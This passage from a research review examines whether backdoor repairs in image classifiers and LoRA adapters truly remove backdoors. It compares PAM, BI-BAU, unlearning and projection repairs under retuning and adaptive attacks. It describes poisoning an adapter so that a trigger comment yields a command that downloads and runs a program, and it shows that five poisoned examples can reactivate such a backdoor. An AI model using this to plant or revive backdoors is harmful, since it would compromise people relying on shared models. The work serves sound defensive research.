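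Their defence, PAM, is a more direct test. At each training step it shifts the weights back towards the backdoored model by a distance ρ, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the unshifted weights. On the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the post-retuning ASR from 33.3% to 0.3% and the repaired model's clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues also report that a larger ρ raised the barrier on the path.

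They then replaced the shift along the path with the one used in FT-SAM, which goes in whatever direction most increases the error. Retuning with the same kind of reconstructed triggers raised the ASR of all four backdoors to between 92% and 100%, compared with 3% to 8% for PAM. This version had already failed on Blended, where the ASR was 42.5% before retuning. The direction of the shift therefore seems to matter.

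These experiments are better evidence than the comparison between repairs because they test the effect of changing the training. Still, PAM trains the shifted model to classify triggered images correctly, so it directly removes the backdoor from points along the path. The results support the idea that clearing the backdoor from more of the path makes relearning harder, but they do not show that distance alone has this effect.

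Moving far from the poisoned model is not enough to remove a backdoor, because weights can change a lot without changing what a network does. For example, the outputs stay the same if two neurons are swapped along with all their connections, or, in networks that use ReLU activations as ResNets do, if the weights into a neuron are doubled and those out of it are halved. A straight line between a repaired model and its starting point is still reasonably meaningful, since fine-tuning rarely swaps neurons. The distance to a separately trained clean model is much harder to interpret.

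FST shows that the location of the change matters too. It replaces the last layer, which has only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights, and the backdoors still returned.

### Evidence from machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, called the forget set, without retraining the model from scratch. It faces much the same problem as backdoor repair, but has a clearer reference for comparison, a model retrained without those examples.

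Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in small image classifiers. In one experiment, the forget set was 10% of CIFAR-10's aeroplane images, chosen because they were unusual. After unlearning, a ResNet-18 classified about half of them correctly, the same as a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on only the remaining training images. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forget set jumped to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. Those methods had therefore left information in the model that they seemed to have removed.

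Typical aeroplanes showed no such difference, presumably because a model can recognise them without having trained on them.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across a range of unlearning methods, the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning, as did whether the two models had linear mode connectivity. They then designed methods that push the weights away from the original model during unlearning. These resisted relearning much better than methods that change only the outputs or internal representations. This is the best evidence that greater distance helps, because the researchers increased the distance deliberately.

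It may not fully apply to backdoors. A network has to memorise unusual images more or less one at a time, but it learns a backdoor as one simple rule from thousands of images and can relearn it from five. A model might have to move much further, or in a more specific direction, to lose such a rule.

Cheng and Amiri found a similar pattern in language models. They mixed the weights of original models with those of versions trained to forget news articles or books. The mixtures behaved like the original model for much of the path toward the unlearned one, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. Word-for-word copying faded before the ability to answer questions about the content. If the threshold lies close to the unlearned model, a small step back would restore the knowledge.

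Their results also count against the basin explanation. With one unlearning method, models along a smooth path differed little in how well they forgot and how well they retained other knowledge, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from one extreme (−100) to the other (+100). Models in the same basin can differ greatly in how much an attacker could extract. The backdoor results fit this, since exact repair and the practical repairs share a basin but respond very differently to retuning.

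Cheng and Amiri also found that averaging the weights of several unlearned models made relearning harder. They attribute this to a smoother landscape around the averaged model, not to its distance from the original. The FT-SAM variant seems to be evidence against this explanation, because it also seeks flat regions but did not prevent relearning. However, the tasks and models were very different, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

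The shape of the landscape could also affect how quickly a model relearns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives an upper limit on the delay before a model relearns forgotten data. The limit depends on the model's loss on that data and on the condition number, the ratio between the landscape's steepest and gentlest curvature. When the ratio is high, gradient descent (ordinary step-by-step training) needs small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions, so it makes slow progress in the gentle ones. Two repaired models equally far from the poisoned one could therefore relearn at different speeds. But the proof assumes a landscape with a single bowl-shaped basin, which neural networks do not have, and an upper limit cannot guarantee that relearning will be slow.

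### Reversing the backdoor's weight change

If direction matters as well as distance, a repair method needs a way to choose the direction. Zhu and colleagues derive one from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Training on a new task often damages performance on an older one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and the damage tends to be greater when the tasks are similar. Most researchers try to prevent this forgetting, but Zhu and colleagues try to cause it for the backdoor alone.

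They treat the model's history as three tasks in sequence: ordinary classification, the backdoor and the repair. Let b be the weight change that the backdoor causes and u the change that the repair causes. In a linearised network, where outputs change in proportion to the weights, the total change in the output for an input x is

g(x) · (b + u)

where g(x) is again the gradient, the response of that output to each weight. Complete unlearning, which means matching the clean model on ordinary and triggered inputs, requires this change to be zero for both kinds.

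Zhu and colleagues assume that the backdoor had no effect on ordinary inputs, so g(x) · b is zero for those inputs. Then g(x) · u must be zero too, which makes the repair orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions that affect ordinary outputs. For triggered inputs, the repair has to cancel the backdoor's effect. The simplest solution is u = −b, a step of the same size in the opposite direction, but other solutions exist if the repair only has to match a limited set of inputs.

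In practice, backdoored networks learn both tasks at once, so the sequence is an idealisation. Zhu and colleagues checked it by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: both tasks together, the backdoor first, and ordinary classification first. All three ended with similar clean accuracy and ASR. In joint training, the ASR peaked within five epochs, long before the network had finished learning the ordinary classes. But they tested only BadNets, whose checkerboard trigger is easy to separate from the content of an image.

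Their defence, BI-BAU, turns the theory partly into a rule about distance. It uses a weighted distance from the backdoored model,

(θ_b − θ)ᵀ F (θ_b − θ)

where θ_b is the backdoored model's weights, θ is the current weights, and F estimates how strongly the weights affect predictions on a given set of images. Training encourages a large distance when F comes from the images used to remove the backdoor, and a small one when F comes from ordinary images. This avoids one weakness of plain distance, since moving weights that have no effect on the predictions contributes nothing.

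Zhu and colleagues also tested the two aims separately on four attacks. Plain adversarial training left an average ASR of 65.7% after retuning. Adding only the terms that counter the backdoor lowered it to 6.8%, while adding only the terms that protect ordinary accuracy raised it to 74.6%. The reduction clearly comes mainly from the terms that counter the backdoor, but these include one that shapes the training images as well as the one for distance, so the test does not isolate the effect of either.

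### When clean and backdoor features overlap

The theory works best if the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate directions. Imagine a network with two weights, where ordinary classification depends only on the first. If the backdoor changes the weights by (0, 5), the repair (0, −5) removes it without affecting ordinary classification. Now suppose the backdoor changes them by (3, 4), which is the same distance. A repair that leaves the first weight alone can undo only the 4. Undoing the 3 as well would change the weight that ordinary classification needs.

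Zhu and colleagues place Refool, SIG and Narcissus in this second group. SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, so the network learns the trigger together with the target class's real features. Refool's faint reflections also produce features that are hard to separate from those of ordinary images.

Their retuning results on CIFAR-10 fit the prediction. These are the average ASRs after retuning, for the three overlapping attacks and for BadNets, Blended, WaNet, IAD and ISSBA:

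| Repair | Refool, SIG and Narcissus | The other five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 92.3% | 62.8% |
| ANP | 81.8% | 26.9% |
| RNP | 67.8% | 36.5% |
| SAU | 90.1% | 76.0% |
| Exact repair | 24.5% | 5.4% |

Some of the practical repairs had already failed before retuning, so the table shows both how hard these backdoors are to remove and how quickly they return.

Almost all of the 24.5% in the exact repair row comes from Refool, since SIG stayed at zero and Narcissus reached only 2.6%. Exact repair lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on the three overlapping attacks and 2.9 points on the other five. SIG and Narcissus could therefore be removed cleanly despite the overlap. The main difficulty may be finding the right direction without the trigger. In the two-weight example, a defender who knew the backdoor's exact change could apply (−3, −4) and restore the clean weights.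 Practical methods have to estimate the change, and errors in the shared direction damage ordinary classification.

The explanation may be different for Refool. Exact repair reduced the Refool model's clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, the smallest loss for any of the ten attacks, so the repair may have moved the weights too little. Measuring the ASR along the path for this model would test the distance explanation. If that explanation is correct, the ASR should rise soon after the path leaves the repaired end.

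Zhu and colleagues also deliberately increased the overlap by training backdoored models so that the features of triggered images moved closer to those of the target class. BI-BAU still kept the average ASR after retuning at 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%. The theory predicts this trade-off when a defender has to estimate the backdoor's direction.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

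The linearised network approximates extremely wide networks well when their weights barely move in training. Its gradient g(x) stays the same during training, so it never develops new features. That is a serious omission here, because leftover features are the usual explanation for quick relearning.

A linearised network that had completely unlearned its backdoor could not relearn it unusually fast. Because the network's gradients are fixed, retuning depends only on the training images, their labels and the model's current outputs. If a repaired model and a clean model gave the same outputs on all the relevant images, the same retuning would change their outputs in the same way. The repaired model could relearn faster only if its outputs still differed from the clean model's. For instance, it might label a frog with a checkerboard correctly but still give "aeroplane" an unusually high score,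 which would not raise the ASR.

In a real network, the gradients depend on the features that earlier training produced. If some neurons still detect the checkerboard, retuning on a few poisoned images could change the model a lot, even if its current outputs match the clean model's. Researchers could separate these two explanations by comparing the full class scores of repaired and clean models on triggered images before retuning. If the scores differ, the repair has failed even by the theory's own standard, and a stricter output test might detect the problem. If they match and the repaired model still relearns faster, the cause must be in the features, which the linear theory holds fixed.

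## Which defences aim at deeper removal, and do they hold?

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), from 2024, and BI-BAU, from 2026, aim to remove more of the backdoor than ordinary repairs do. Both did much better in their developers' tests, but PAM did far worse when another team tested it.

### How PAM works

PAM needs triggered images, and the defender does not have the trigger. Min and colleagues therefore use BTI-DBF to produce a stand-in. The repair then goes as follows:

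1. Run BTI-DBF on the backdoored model, put the stand-in trigger on clean images, and keep their correct labels. Mix these with ordinary clean images.
2. Make a copy, W, of the backdoored weights W0.
3. Shift W by a fixed distance ρ towards W0.
4. On a batch of the mixed images, calculate the correction that would reduce the shifted model's error.
5. Apply that correction to the unshifted W, and return to step 3 with the next batch.

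In symbols, with η as the learning rate:

W_shifted = W + ρ · (W0 − W) / ‖W0 − W‖

W_new = W − η · (gradient of the loss at W_shifted)

Suppose W already labels a frog with the stand-in trigger as a frog. Its error is then close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning would hardly change it. The shifted model is nearer to the backdoored one and may still label the frog "aeroplane", which produces a large correction. Applying this correction to W moves it further from the backdoor than a correction based on its own error would.

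The shifted model lies between W and W0, as Min and colleagues describe, only when the two are more than ρ apart. If they are 3 units apart and ρ is 0.9, the shift moves the model 30% of the way back to W0. Early in the repair, the distance is smaller than ρ, so the shift overshoots W0. At the first step, W and W0 are identical and the formula gives no direction, so the code presumably treats that step as a special case.

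Like PAM, sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) calculates its correction at shifted weights. FT-SAM shifts them in the direction that increases the error fastest, while PAM always shifts them towards the one model known to contain the backdoor. FT-SAM needs an extra gradient calculation at each step to find its direction, but PAM finds its direction by subtraction and so needs only one gradient calculation per step.

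### The 2024 results

In the running case (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning), PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.24%, and retuning raised it only to 4.55%. BTI-DBF alone, with the same kind of stand-in triggers, had ended at 92.1%, so the shift towards W0 made a large difference. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

PAM did similarly well at 10% poisoning and on the two larger networks, with averages between 3.7% and 5.0% after retuning. On CIFAR-100 the average was 0.95%, but on Tiny ImageNet it was 7.48%, compared with 0.88% for exact repair. Min and colleagues write that the average was below 4.5% across all three datasets. This is true of the mean of the three, which is about 4.3%, but not of Tiny ImageNet alone. They also put the loss of clean accuracy at about two points, but PAM lost 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet.

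The step size ρ is a bigger problem. Min and colleagues chose it separately for each attack on CIFAR-10 (0.5 for Blended and SSBA, 0.9 for BadNets and LC), but a defender does not know which attack was used and cannot measure the ASR.

They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy, which a defender can check, stays above a threshold such as 92%. For Blended, every value they tested from 0.1 to 0.7 met that threshold, but the ASR after retuning ranged from 33.3% down to 2.6%. Choosing the largest value that passed would have worked well there. But 92% is a sensible threshold only for a model that starts near 94%. A defender with a different model would have to decide how much accuracy to give up without seeing how much that lowers the ASR after retuning.

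### PAM in the 2026 re-test

Zhu and colleagues tested PAM against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with much worse results:

| Attack | BTI-DBF, after retuning | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after retuning | PAM, under QRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.6% | 0.0% | 58.1% | 11.0% |
| Blended | 96.5% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 97.7% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 16.6% |
| Refool | 88.7% | 6.7% | 82.5% | 68.2% |
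| IAD | 29.1% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| ISSBA | 2.3% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| SIG | 92.9% | 4.0% | 69.6% | 34.2% |
| Narcissus | 95.4% | 0.0% | 72.7% | 57.9% |
| Adap-Blend | 61.2% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 31.0% | 28.4% | 45.6% | 38.3% |
| Average | 68.3% | 12.9% | 45.18% | 30.72% |

PAM beat BTI-DBF on average, but about two-thirds of the improvement came from Blended and WaNet. PAM did worse than BTI-DBF on the two adaptive attacks.

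Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's weaker results to its reliance on BTI-DBF for a stand-in trigger. If the stand-in misses part of the real trigger, PAM removes the backdoor from the path to the backdoored model only for the part that BTI-DBF found. They expect this to happen most when the backdoor's features overlap with those of ordinary images. The results for Refool, SIG and Narcissus are consistent with this explanation, with attack success rates averaging 75% after retuning. PAM had reduced all three to below 7% beforehand, so the stand-ins were good enough for PAM to pass the usual test but did not prevent relearning.

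BadNets does not fit the poor-reconstruction explanation, because BTI-DBF recovers its checkerboard trigger well. At the same 10% poisoning rate, BadNets was at 1.5% after PAM and retuning in the 2024 results, but at 58.1% in the 2026 results. The step size may be part of the reason, because BadNets needed the larger value in 2024 and the 2026 settings do not include one for PAM. The backdoored models and the described retuning data also differed. Giving PAM the real trigger would separate these explanations, because if BadNets still returned, poor reconstruction could not be the cause.

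PAM also lost 7.2 points of clean accuracy in the re-test, far more than in 2024, so too small a change to the model cannot be the whole explanation for its failure.

### How BI-BAU creates its training images

For each clean image, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) searches for a small change that has the same effect as the real trigger, without reconstructing a trigger in advance. The changed image should get the attacker's label from the backdoored model but its correct label from a clean model. Training the model under repair on these images with their correct labels should then counteract the backdoor, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

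The defender has no clean model, so they use the current state of the model under repair instead. Zhu and colleagues call this a blind inversion problem because both the images and the clean model are unknown. They alternate between finding image changes using the current model and improving the model using those images. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way of estimating two unknowns that depend on each other.

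The search for an image change δ maximises

−loss(backdoored(x + δ), t) − λ1 · content + λ2 · direction

where x is a clean image and t is the attacker's label. The content term is low when the current model still recognises the original object. It gives 80% of its weight to the correct label and 20% to matching the backdoored model's output on the unchanged image. The direction term rewards changes that move the image's internal features along the difference between the backdoored model's last layer and the current one. Both λ1 and λ2 are 1. The search takes 20 steps and can change a pixel value by up to 25/255.

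The direction term also contains a setting k, which determines the preferred angle β between the change in features and the image's original features. The term includes −cos(β + k · 90°), which is largest when β is 180° − k · 90°. When k is 1, the preferred change is at right angles to the original features and leaves them intact. When k is 0, it directly opposes them, so the search weakens the frog features to get closer to the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues use 0.8 for most attacks, which favours an angle of 108°.

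There is some tension in this design because the current model has little to learn from a changed image it already classifies correctly. This may explain why adding only the terms that protect ordinary accuracy made retuning more successful in the ablation test.

The defender may not know the attacker's target label either, so an untargeted version of BI-BAU searches for changes that make the backdoored model give any wrong label.

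### Two penalties on the weights

When BI-BAU updates the model, it minimises the ordinary error on clean images together with

loss(current(x + δ), y) + γ1 / (1 + D_u) + γ2 · D_c

where y is the correct label. D_c and D_u are two versions of the weighted distance from the backdoored model introduced earlier. BI-BAU calculates the weighting F, called the Fisher information matrix, on clean images for D_c and on the changed images for D_u.

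The D_c term keeps ordinary classification near its starting point, as in elastic weight consolidation, a continual learning method that protects old skills during new training. The D_u term pushes backdoor-related parameters away. This term is 1 when D_u is 0, 0.5 when D_u is 1 and 0.1 when D_u is 9. The push therefore fades once the model has moved far enough.

A full Fisher matrix for 11 million weights would have about 120 trillion entries, so the method presumably keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, as elastic weight consolidation usually does. It would then ignore how weights act together.

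In the four-attack ablation, the complete method had an average ASR of 5.5% after retuning and a clean accuracy of 84.2%. Without the terms that protect clean accuracy, the figures were 6.8% and 80.8%, so these terms preserved more than three points of accuracy without weakening the removal.

### Does BI-BAU hold?

These are the averages over ten attacks in the tests by Zhu and colleagues:

| Model and dataset | Version | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, repaired | ASR after repair | After retuning | Under QRA |
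|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 90.32% | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 90.32% | 83.57% | 3.97% | 16.74% | 6.53% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Untargeted | 47.82% | 36.29% | 4.44% | 31.91% | 7.43% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Targeted | 47.82% | 33.74% | 5.29% | 13.53% | 4.68% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 95.17% | 87.11% | 5.40% | 19.30% | 10.27% |
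| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 95.17% | 89.47% | 2.94% | 18.45% | 5.08% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the untargeted version came close to exact repair, which averaged 10.04% after retuning. Eight of the ten backdoors stayed below 20%, but SIG rose from 0.5% to 33.8% and Narcissus from 9.9% to 20.9%. After the targeted version, SIG returned to 64.2%. SIG and Narcissus are the two clean-label attacks, and the theory behind BI-BAU predicts trouble with attacks of this kind.

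The results on Tiny ImageNet are less encouraging. After untargeted BI-BAU, retuning restored the attack success rate to 96.7% for SIG and 66.7% for Narcissus. The pruning method RNP did about as well on the seven of ten backdoors it had reduced to below 10%. Those seven averaged 16.0% after retuning, compared with 18.7% after untargeted BI-BAU. RNP also kept about five more points of clean accuracy. BI-BAU's advantage on this dataset is mainly that it suppressed the other three backdoors before retuning.

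The targeted version did much better on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because each image has 199 possible wrong labels. The untargeted version searches for any wrong label, so it may rarely find the attacker's, and its training images would then seldom resemble the backdoor. Knowing the attacker's label would matter less on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong labels. If this explanation is correct, the untargeted version will perform worst on tasks with many classes.

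Zhu and colleagues made the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, by fine-tuning CLIP's public weights on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for ten epochs. Individual results varied a lot, although the averages look good. BadNets, usually an easy case, returned from 3.3% to 55.0% after the untargeted repair, and IAD returned to 47.7% after the targeted one. The untargeted repair also reduced clean accuracy on the Blended model from 95.3% to 73.0%. The comparison includes no clean Vision Transformer, so it is unclear how much of the relearning was due to the old backdoor.

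BI-BAU shares a weakness with PAM, in that its settings were changed to suit the attack. Zhu and colleagues lowered k from 0.8 to 0.4 for Refool and to 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks. For these harder attacks they also used a learning rate five times as high and reduced γ2 from 1 to 0.01, which almost switches off the penalty that protects ordinary accuracy. A real defender would have to guess which kind of attack they were facing, or use the stronger settings every time and accept the loss of accuracy. The published averages do not show how much either choice would worsen the results.

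BI-BAU adds a modest amount of computing time. Twenty epochs on CIFAR-10 took 418 seconds with ResNet-18, compared with 308 for the standard training that BI-BAU extends. With the Vision Transformer, they took 947 seconds, compared with 578. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF were the slowest repairs because they train extra models to reconstruct triggers. PAM starts with BTI-DBF, so it also takes that extra time.

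### What deeper removal costs in accuracy

Part of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning on a small set of images, and even exact repair has some:

| Dataset and test | Backdoored | Exact repair | BTI-DBF | PAM | BI-BAU, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 94.6% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | n/a |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 78.8% | 76.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | n/a |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2024 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 68.2% | n/a |
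| CIFAR-10, 2026 | 90.3% | 87.4% | 85.9% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 2026 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 36.3% |

In 2024, PAM's deeper removal lowered accuracy barely more than BTI-DBF did, but in 2026 the difference was about three points. BI-BAU lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six points, raising the share of ordinary images the model gets wrong from 9.7% to 15.8%, an increase many users would notice.

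The 2024 and 2026 figures for Tiny ImageNet cannot be compared directly, because Min and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels, while Zhu and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel images.

These defences would probably reduce accuracy more if the defender had less clean data. The 2026 tests allowed 5% of the training set, or 250 images per class on CIFAR-10. In the broader comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, BTI-DBF lost a median of 7.8% of the original accuracy with 100 images per class and 26.0% with two. SAU lost 4.5% and 23.5%. PAM depends on BTI-DBF, and BI-BAU uses adversarial training as SAU does, so both could also lose more accuracy with less data.

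### Deleting weights or starting again

A defender could also delete the suspect weights and retrain the network to recover what it needs. Lin, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024). They first train a copy of the backdoored model to fail on clean images. The neurons whose weights change most tend to be the same ones that change most when a model unlearns real poisoned images, so they are likely to be involved in the backdoor. In the original model, they then take the 15% of neurons that changed most and set the most-changed 70% of those neurons' weights to zero.

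In tests with four attacks, deletion brought the ASR to zero but left clean accuracy at only 81% to 83%. Deleting whole neurons would have lowered it by another 6 to 11 points. Plain fine-tuning on clean images then restored accuracy to about 91%, but the ASR rose to between 1.7% and 7.6%. To counter this, Lin and colleagues penalise large gradients during fine-tuning, because they found that neurons in backdoored models have larger gradients than those in clean ones. With the penalty, the ASR stayed between 1.4% and 2.6%. Over eight attacks, the complete method gave an average ASR of 2.2% and slightly better clean accuracy than the backdoored models.

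This result is excellent by the usual measures, but FST also passed those measures before it failed the retuning test. ASR rose during fine-tuning on clean images alone, which suggests that something useful to the backdoor survived the deletion. The gradient penalty also may not stop relearning. The method approximates it by mixing the ordinary correction with one calculated at weights shifted to increase the error. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning works in much the same way, and Min and colleagues found that using it on stand-in triggers did not prevent reactivation.

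All these methods begin with the backdoored weights. A defender could instead train a freshly initialised network to imitate the repaired model. NAD also trains a student, but its student is the original backdoored model. A fresh student would inherit no neurons that detect the checkerboard, and could learn about the trigger only from the teacher's answers. If none of the images used for imitation contained a checkerboard, the student should learn little about it. It should then learn the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model, which the retuning test could check.

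The difficulty is getting enough data, because a network with random weights needs far more than 2,500 images to reach good accuracy. Unlabelled images could help, since the teacher supplies the labels. But if the defender collected them from the source that the attacker had poisoned, some might carry the trigger, and an imperfectly repaired teacher could pass the attacker's label on to the new network.

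Starting again is easier when the backdoor is in a small, removable part, such as a LoRA adapter (a small pair of matrices added to a frozen language model). In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), one epoch of training on five poisoned examples restored a repaired adapter's backdoor to 100%, but left the base model without the adapter at 0%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who expects a particular repair can prepare the backdoor to survive it. Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU against such an attack, using the models in which they had increased the overlap between backdoor and ordinary features. The backdoors stayed suppressed, with an average ASR of 5.1% under QRA, but the repair lowered clean accuracy by 17.6 points.

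The attacker lost little by using this attack, since the two backdoored models still had a clean accuracy of about 92% and attack success rates of 81% and 92%. The attacker can force the defender to choose between a badly damaged model and a milder repair that may leave the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues accept that an attack with even more overlap might evade BI-BAU completely.

*Plato's Form* includes a similar test of a language-model repair. The attacker works out which components the repair will weaken and amplifies the backdoor in them beforehand. Amplifying it by a factor of 1.5 reduced clean accuracy on an emotion-classification task to 48.3%, compared with 91% for a clean model, and a factor of 2 made the output incoherent. With milder amplification, the backdoor did not survive the repair. Unlike the attacker facing BI-BAU, this one had to damage their own model to gain anything.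 However, the test measured whether the backdoor survives the repair, not whether someone can reactivate it afterwards.

In the BI-BAU test, too, the attacker adapted the poisoning but not the retuning or QRA. QRA is a weak check on a model that resists retuning, because QRA's generator learns from the retuned copy. BI-BAU also trains the model to withstand pixel changes of up to 25/255, while QRA allows only 16/255, so some of the model's resistance may be general robustness to small changes. Such robustness cannot be the whole explanation, because SAU also uses adversarial training, and QRA still restored the backdoors in SAU models to an average of 45.7%.

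A stronger attacker would search for a perturbation directly on the model repaired with BI-BAU, as Zhu, Liang and Wu did with earlier repairs. The attacker would also try several learning rates and sets of poisoned images when retuning.

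## Do language and vision-language models show the same effect?

Researchers have to train a separate clean model to judge a retuning test on an image classifier, but not on a LoRA adapter, because switching the adapter off restores the clean base model. Adapters are also a plausible place for a backdoor, because people share them on public websites and an attacker can plant a backdoor in one by changing less than 1% of a model's weights.

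In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao study reactivation in such adapters. Most of their tests use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights. They trained an adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. Each poisoned instruction ended with a code comment, "cf_debug_mode", and the attacker's chosen reply was a command that downloads and runs a program from a placeholder address. When the comment was present, the trained model gave this command for all 12 test instructions.

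### Projecting out one direction

An adapter has a pair of matrices, A and B, for each part of the model it modifies, which makes 168 pairs in this case. For an input z, the pair adds a constant multiple of BAz to that part's output. Matrix A compresses z into eight numbers, and B turns those into a change in the output.

To repair the adapter, Fu and Gao ran 12 ordinary instructions through the model, with and without each of six suffixes, and recorded how each suffix shifted the output of every pair. For each pair they found the direction u in which the 72 shifts varied most, and removed it from B:

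B_repaired = (I − uuᵀ)B

Here I is the identity matrix and u has length 1. As a small example, suppose that A produces two numbers, the output also has two, and

B = [4, 0; 3, 5]

with the semicolon separating the rows. If the trigger raises the first of A's numbers by 1, the output shifts by the first column, (4, 3). The direction u is then (0.8, 0.6), so

I − uuᵀ = [0.36, −0.48; −0.48, 0.64]

B_repaired = [0, −2.4; 0, 3.2]

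The first column is now zero, so the trigger no longer shifts the output. The second column has also lost its component along u, which reduces its length from 5 to 4, although the trigger never used that column. A is unchanged, and its first number still rises whenever the trigger is present.

This repair reduced the average ASR from 60.4% to 0% on the 12 instructions with 20 suffixes, some of which only resembled the trigger. Fu and Gao had used the same 12 instructions to find the directions, but the ASR also fell from 70.3% to 0% on 50 new instructions. The repair took about five seconds.

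It worked even when all six suffixes were polite phrases such as "thank you", so the defender does not need the trigger. Fu and Gao attribute this to B stretching its input much more in one direction than in the others. Almost any change to the instruction then shifts the output mainly in that direction, and in these adapters the trigger did too.

### Five poisoned examples

For the retuning test, Fu and Gao merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter, and trained that on five poisoned examples. They measured the ASR on 12 instructions after each epoch:

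| Starting model | First-epoch loss | ASR before retuning | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 2.270 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 ordinary examples only | 3.020 | 0% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Repaired adapter | 0.399 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

After two epochs, the repaired adapter and the base model have similarly high ASRs. This doesn't show whether the repair left any of the backdoor behind, because at most ten training steps on poisoned text are enough to plant it in a model that never had it. In the first epoch, however, the repaired adapter's ASR rose from 0% to 100% while the base model's stayed at 0%, which is evidence that some of the backdoor survived the repair.

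The loss shows how large the head start was. If it is averaged per token (a word or part of a word), as language-model loss normally is, a loss of 0.399 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 67%, compared with 10% for a loss of 2.270. The repaired model never produced the attacker's command by itself, yet it still assigned a high probability to the text of that command. The 0.399 loss reflects some learning during the epoch, but researchers could calculate the same loss before any retuning. That would probably have shown that this repair was incomplete, which the ASR did not.

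The adapter trained on ordinary examples is a useful second control. It learned the technical command more slowly than the base model did, which is evidence against the idea that any adapter trained on technical instructions would learn such a command quickly. Fu and Gao did not test whether the repaired adapter would learn an unfamiliar trigger and command just as fast.

The result also holds for other repairs. Adapters repaired with pruning methods adapted from image classifiers, or with several published methods designed for adapters, reached between 91.7% and 100% after one epoch. The result held too for a backdoor that produces a phishing message in Chinese. The base model learned this backdoor faster, reaching 25% after one epoch, but the repaired adapter again reached 100%.

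### What gives the repaired adapter its head start?

Removing one direction from B does not remove all of the trigger's effect. In the small example, the trigger might raise A's first number by 1 and its second by 0.2 on another instruction. Without the repair, the output would shift by (4, 4), which has length 5.7. With the repair, it shifts by (−0.48, 0.64), which has length 0.8, so about 14% of the trigger's effect remains. Fu and Gao call this remainder the residual trigger energy.

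They varied it by removing directions from both A and B, one more in each round:

| Rounds | Trigger effect remaining | First-epoch loss | ASR after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30% | 0.424 | 100% |
| 2 | 36.56% | 0.883 | 100% |
| 3 | 28.43% | 1.236 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.72% | 1.558 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.85% | 1.770 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.36% | 1.978 | 0% |

(The paper calls the second column both a norm and an energy. Energy is the square of the norm, so if these are norms, the energy remaining falls from about 34% to 1.5%. The order is the same either way.)

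The head start shrank steadily as the remainder shrank. After two epochs the ASR was 100% in every row, the same as the clean base model reaches. But each round also removes more of the adapter as a whole, and removing all of it would leave the base model, so the ASR could be falling simply because less of the adapter remains.

Two sets of controls test whether the adapter's size explains its head start. Fu and Gao added random noise to the backdoored adapter until it was more than twice as large, and its ASR still returned to 100% in one epoch. Then they scrambled B with a random rotation or a random shuffle, which kept the adapter's size but changed its directions. The head start disappeared, with an ASR of 0% after one epoch and a loss close to the base model's. So the adapter's directions matter, and its size alone doesn't explain the head start. But scrambling destroys everything the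 adapter has learned, including its ordinary skills. I would be more convinced that the trigger's directions are responsible if removing six unrelated directions left the head start in place.

Fu and Gao also give a mathematical reason why a repair that changes only B is easy to undo. When training continues on a poisoned example, the gradient for B is proportional to

g aᵀ

where a is the list of numbers that A produces for that example, and g is the gradient at the output. In the small example, a still has a large first entry when the trigger is present. If the attacker's reply requires the output to move towards (4, 3), the first training step adds a multiple of (4, 3) to B's first column, and so starts to restore exactly what the repair removed.

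In the real adapter, the gradient had some component along the removed direction in all 168 pairs, as almost any gradient would for any given direction. That component made up 3.5% of the squared gradient on average, about 31 times what Fu and Gao expect from a random direction. However, their estimate assumes every pair has 896 outputs, and some have 128 or 4,864.

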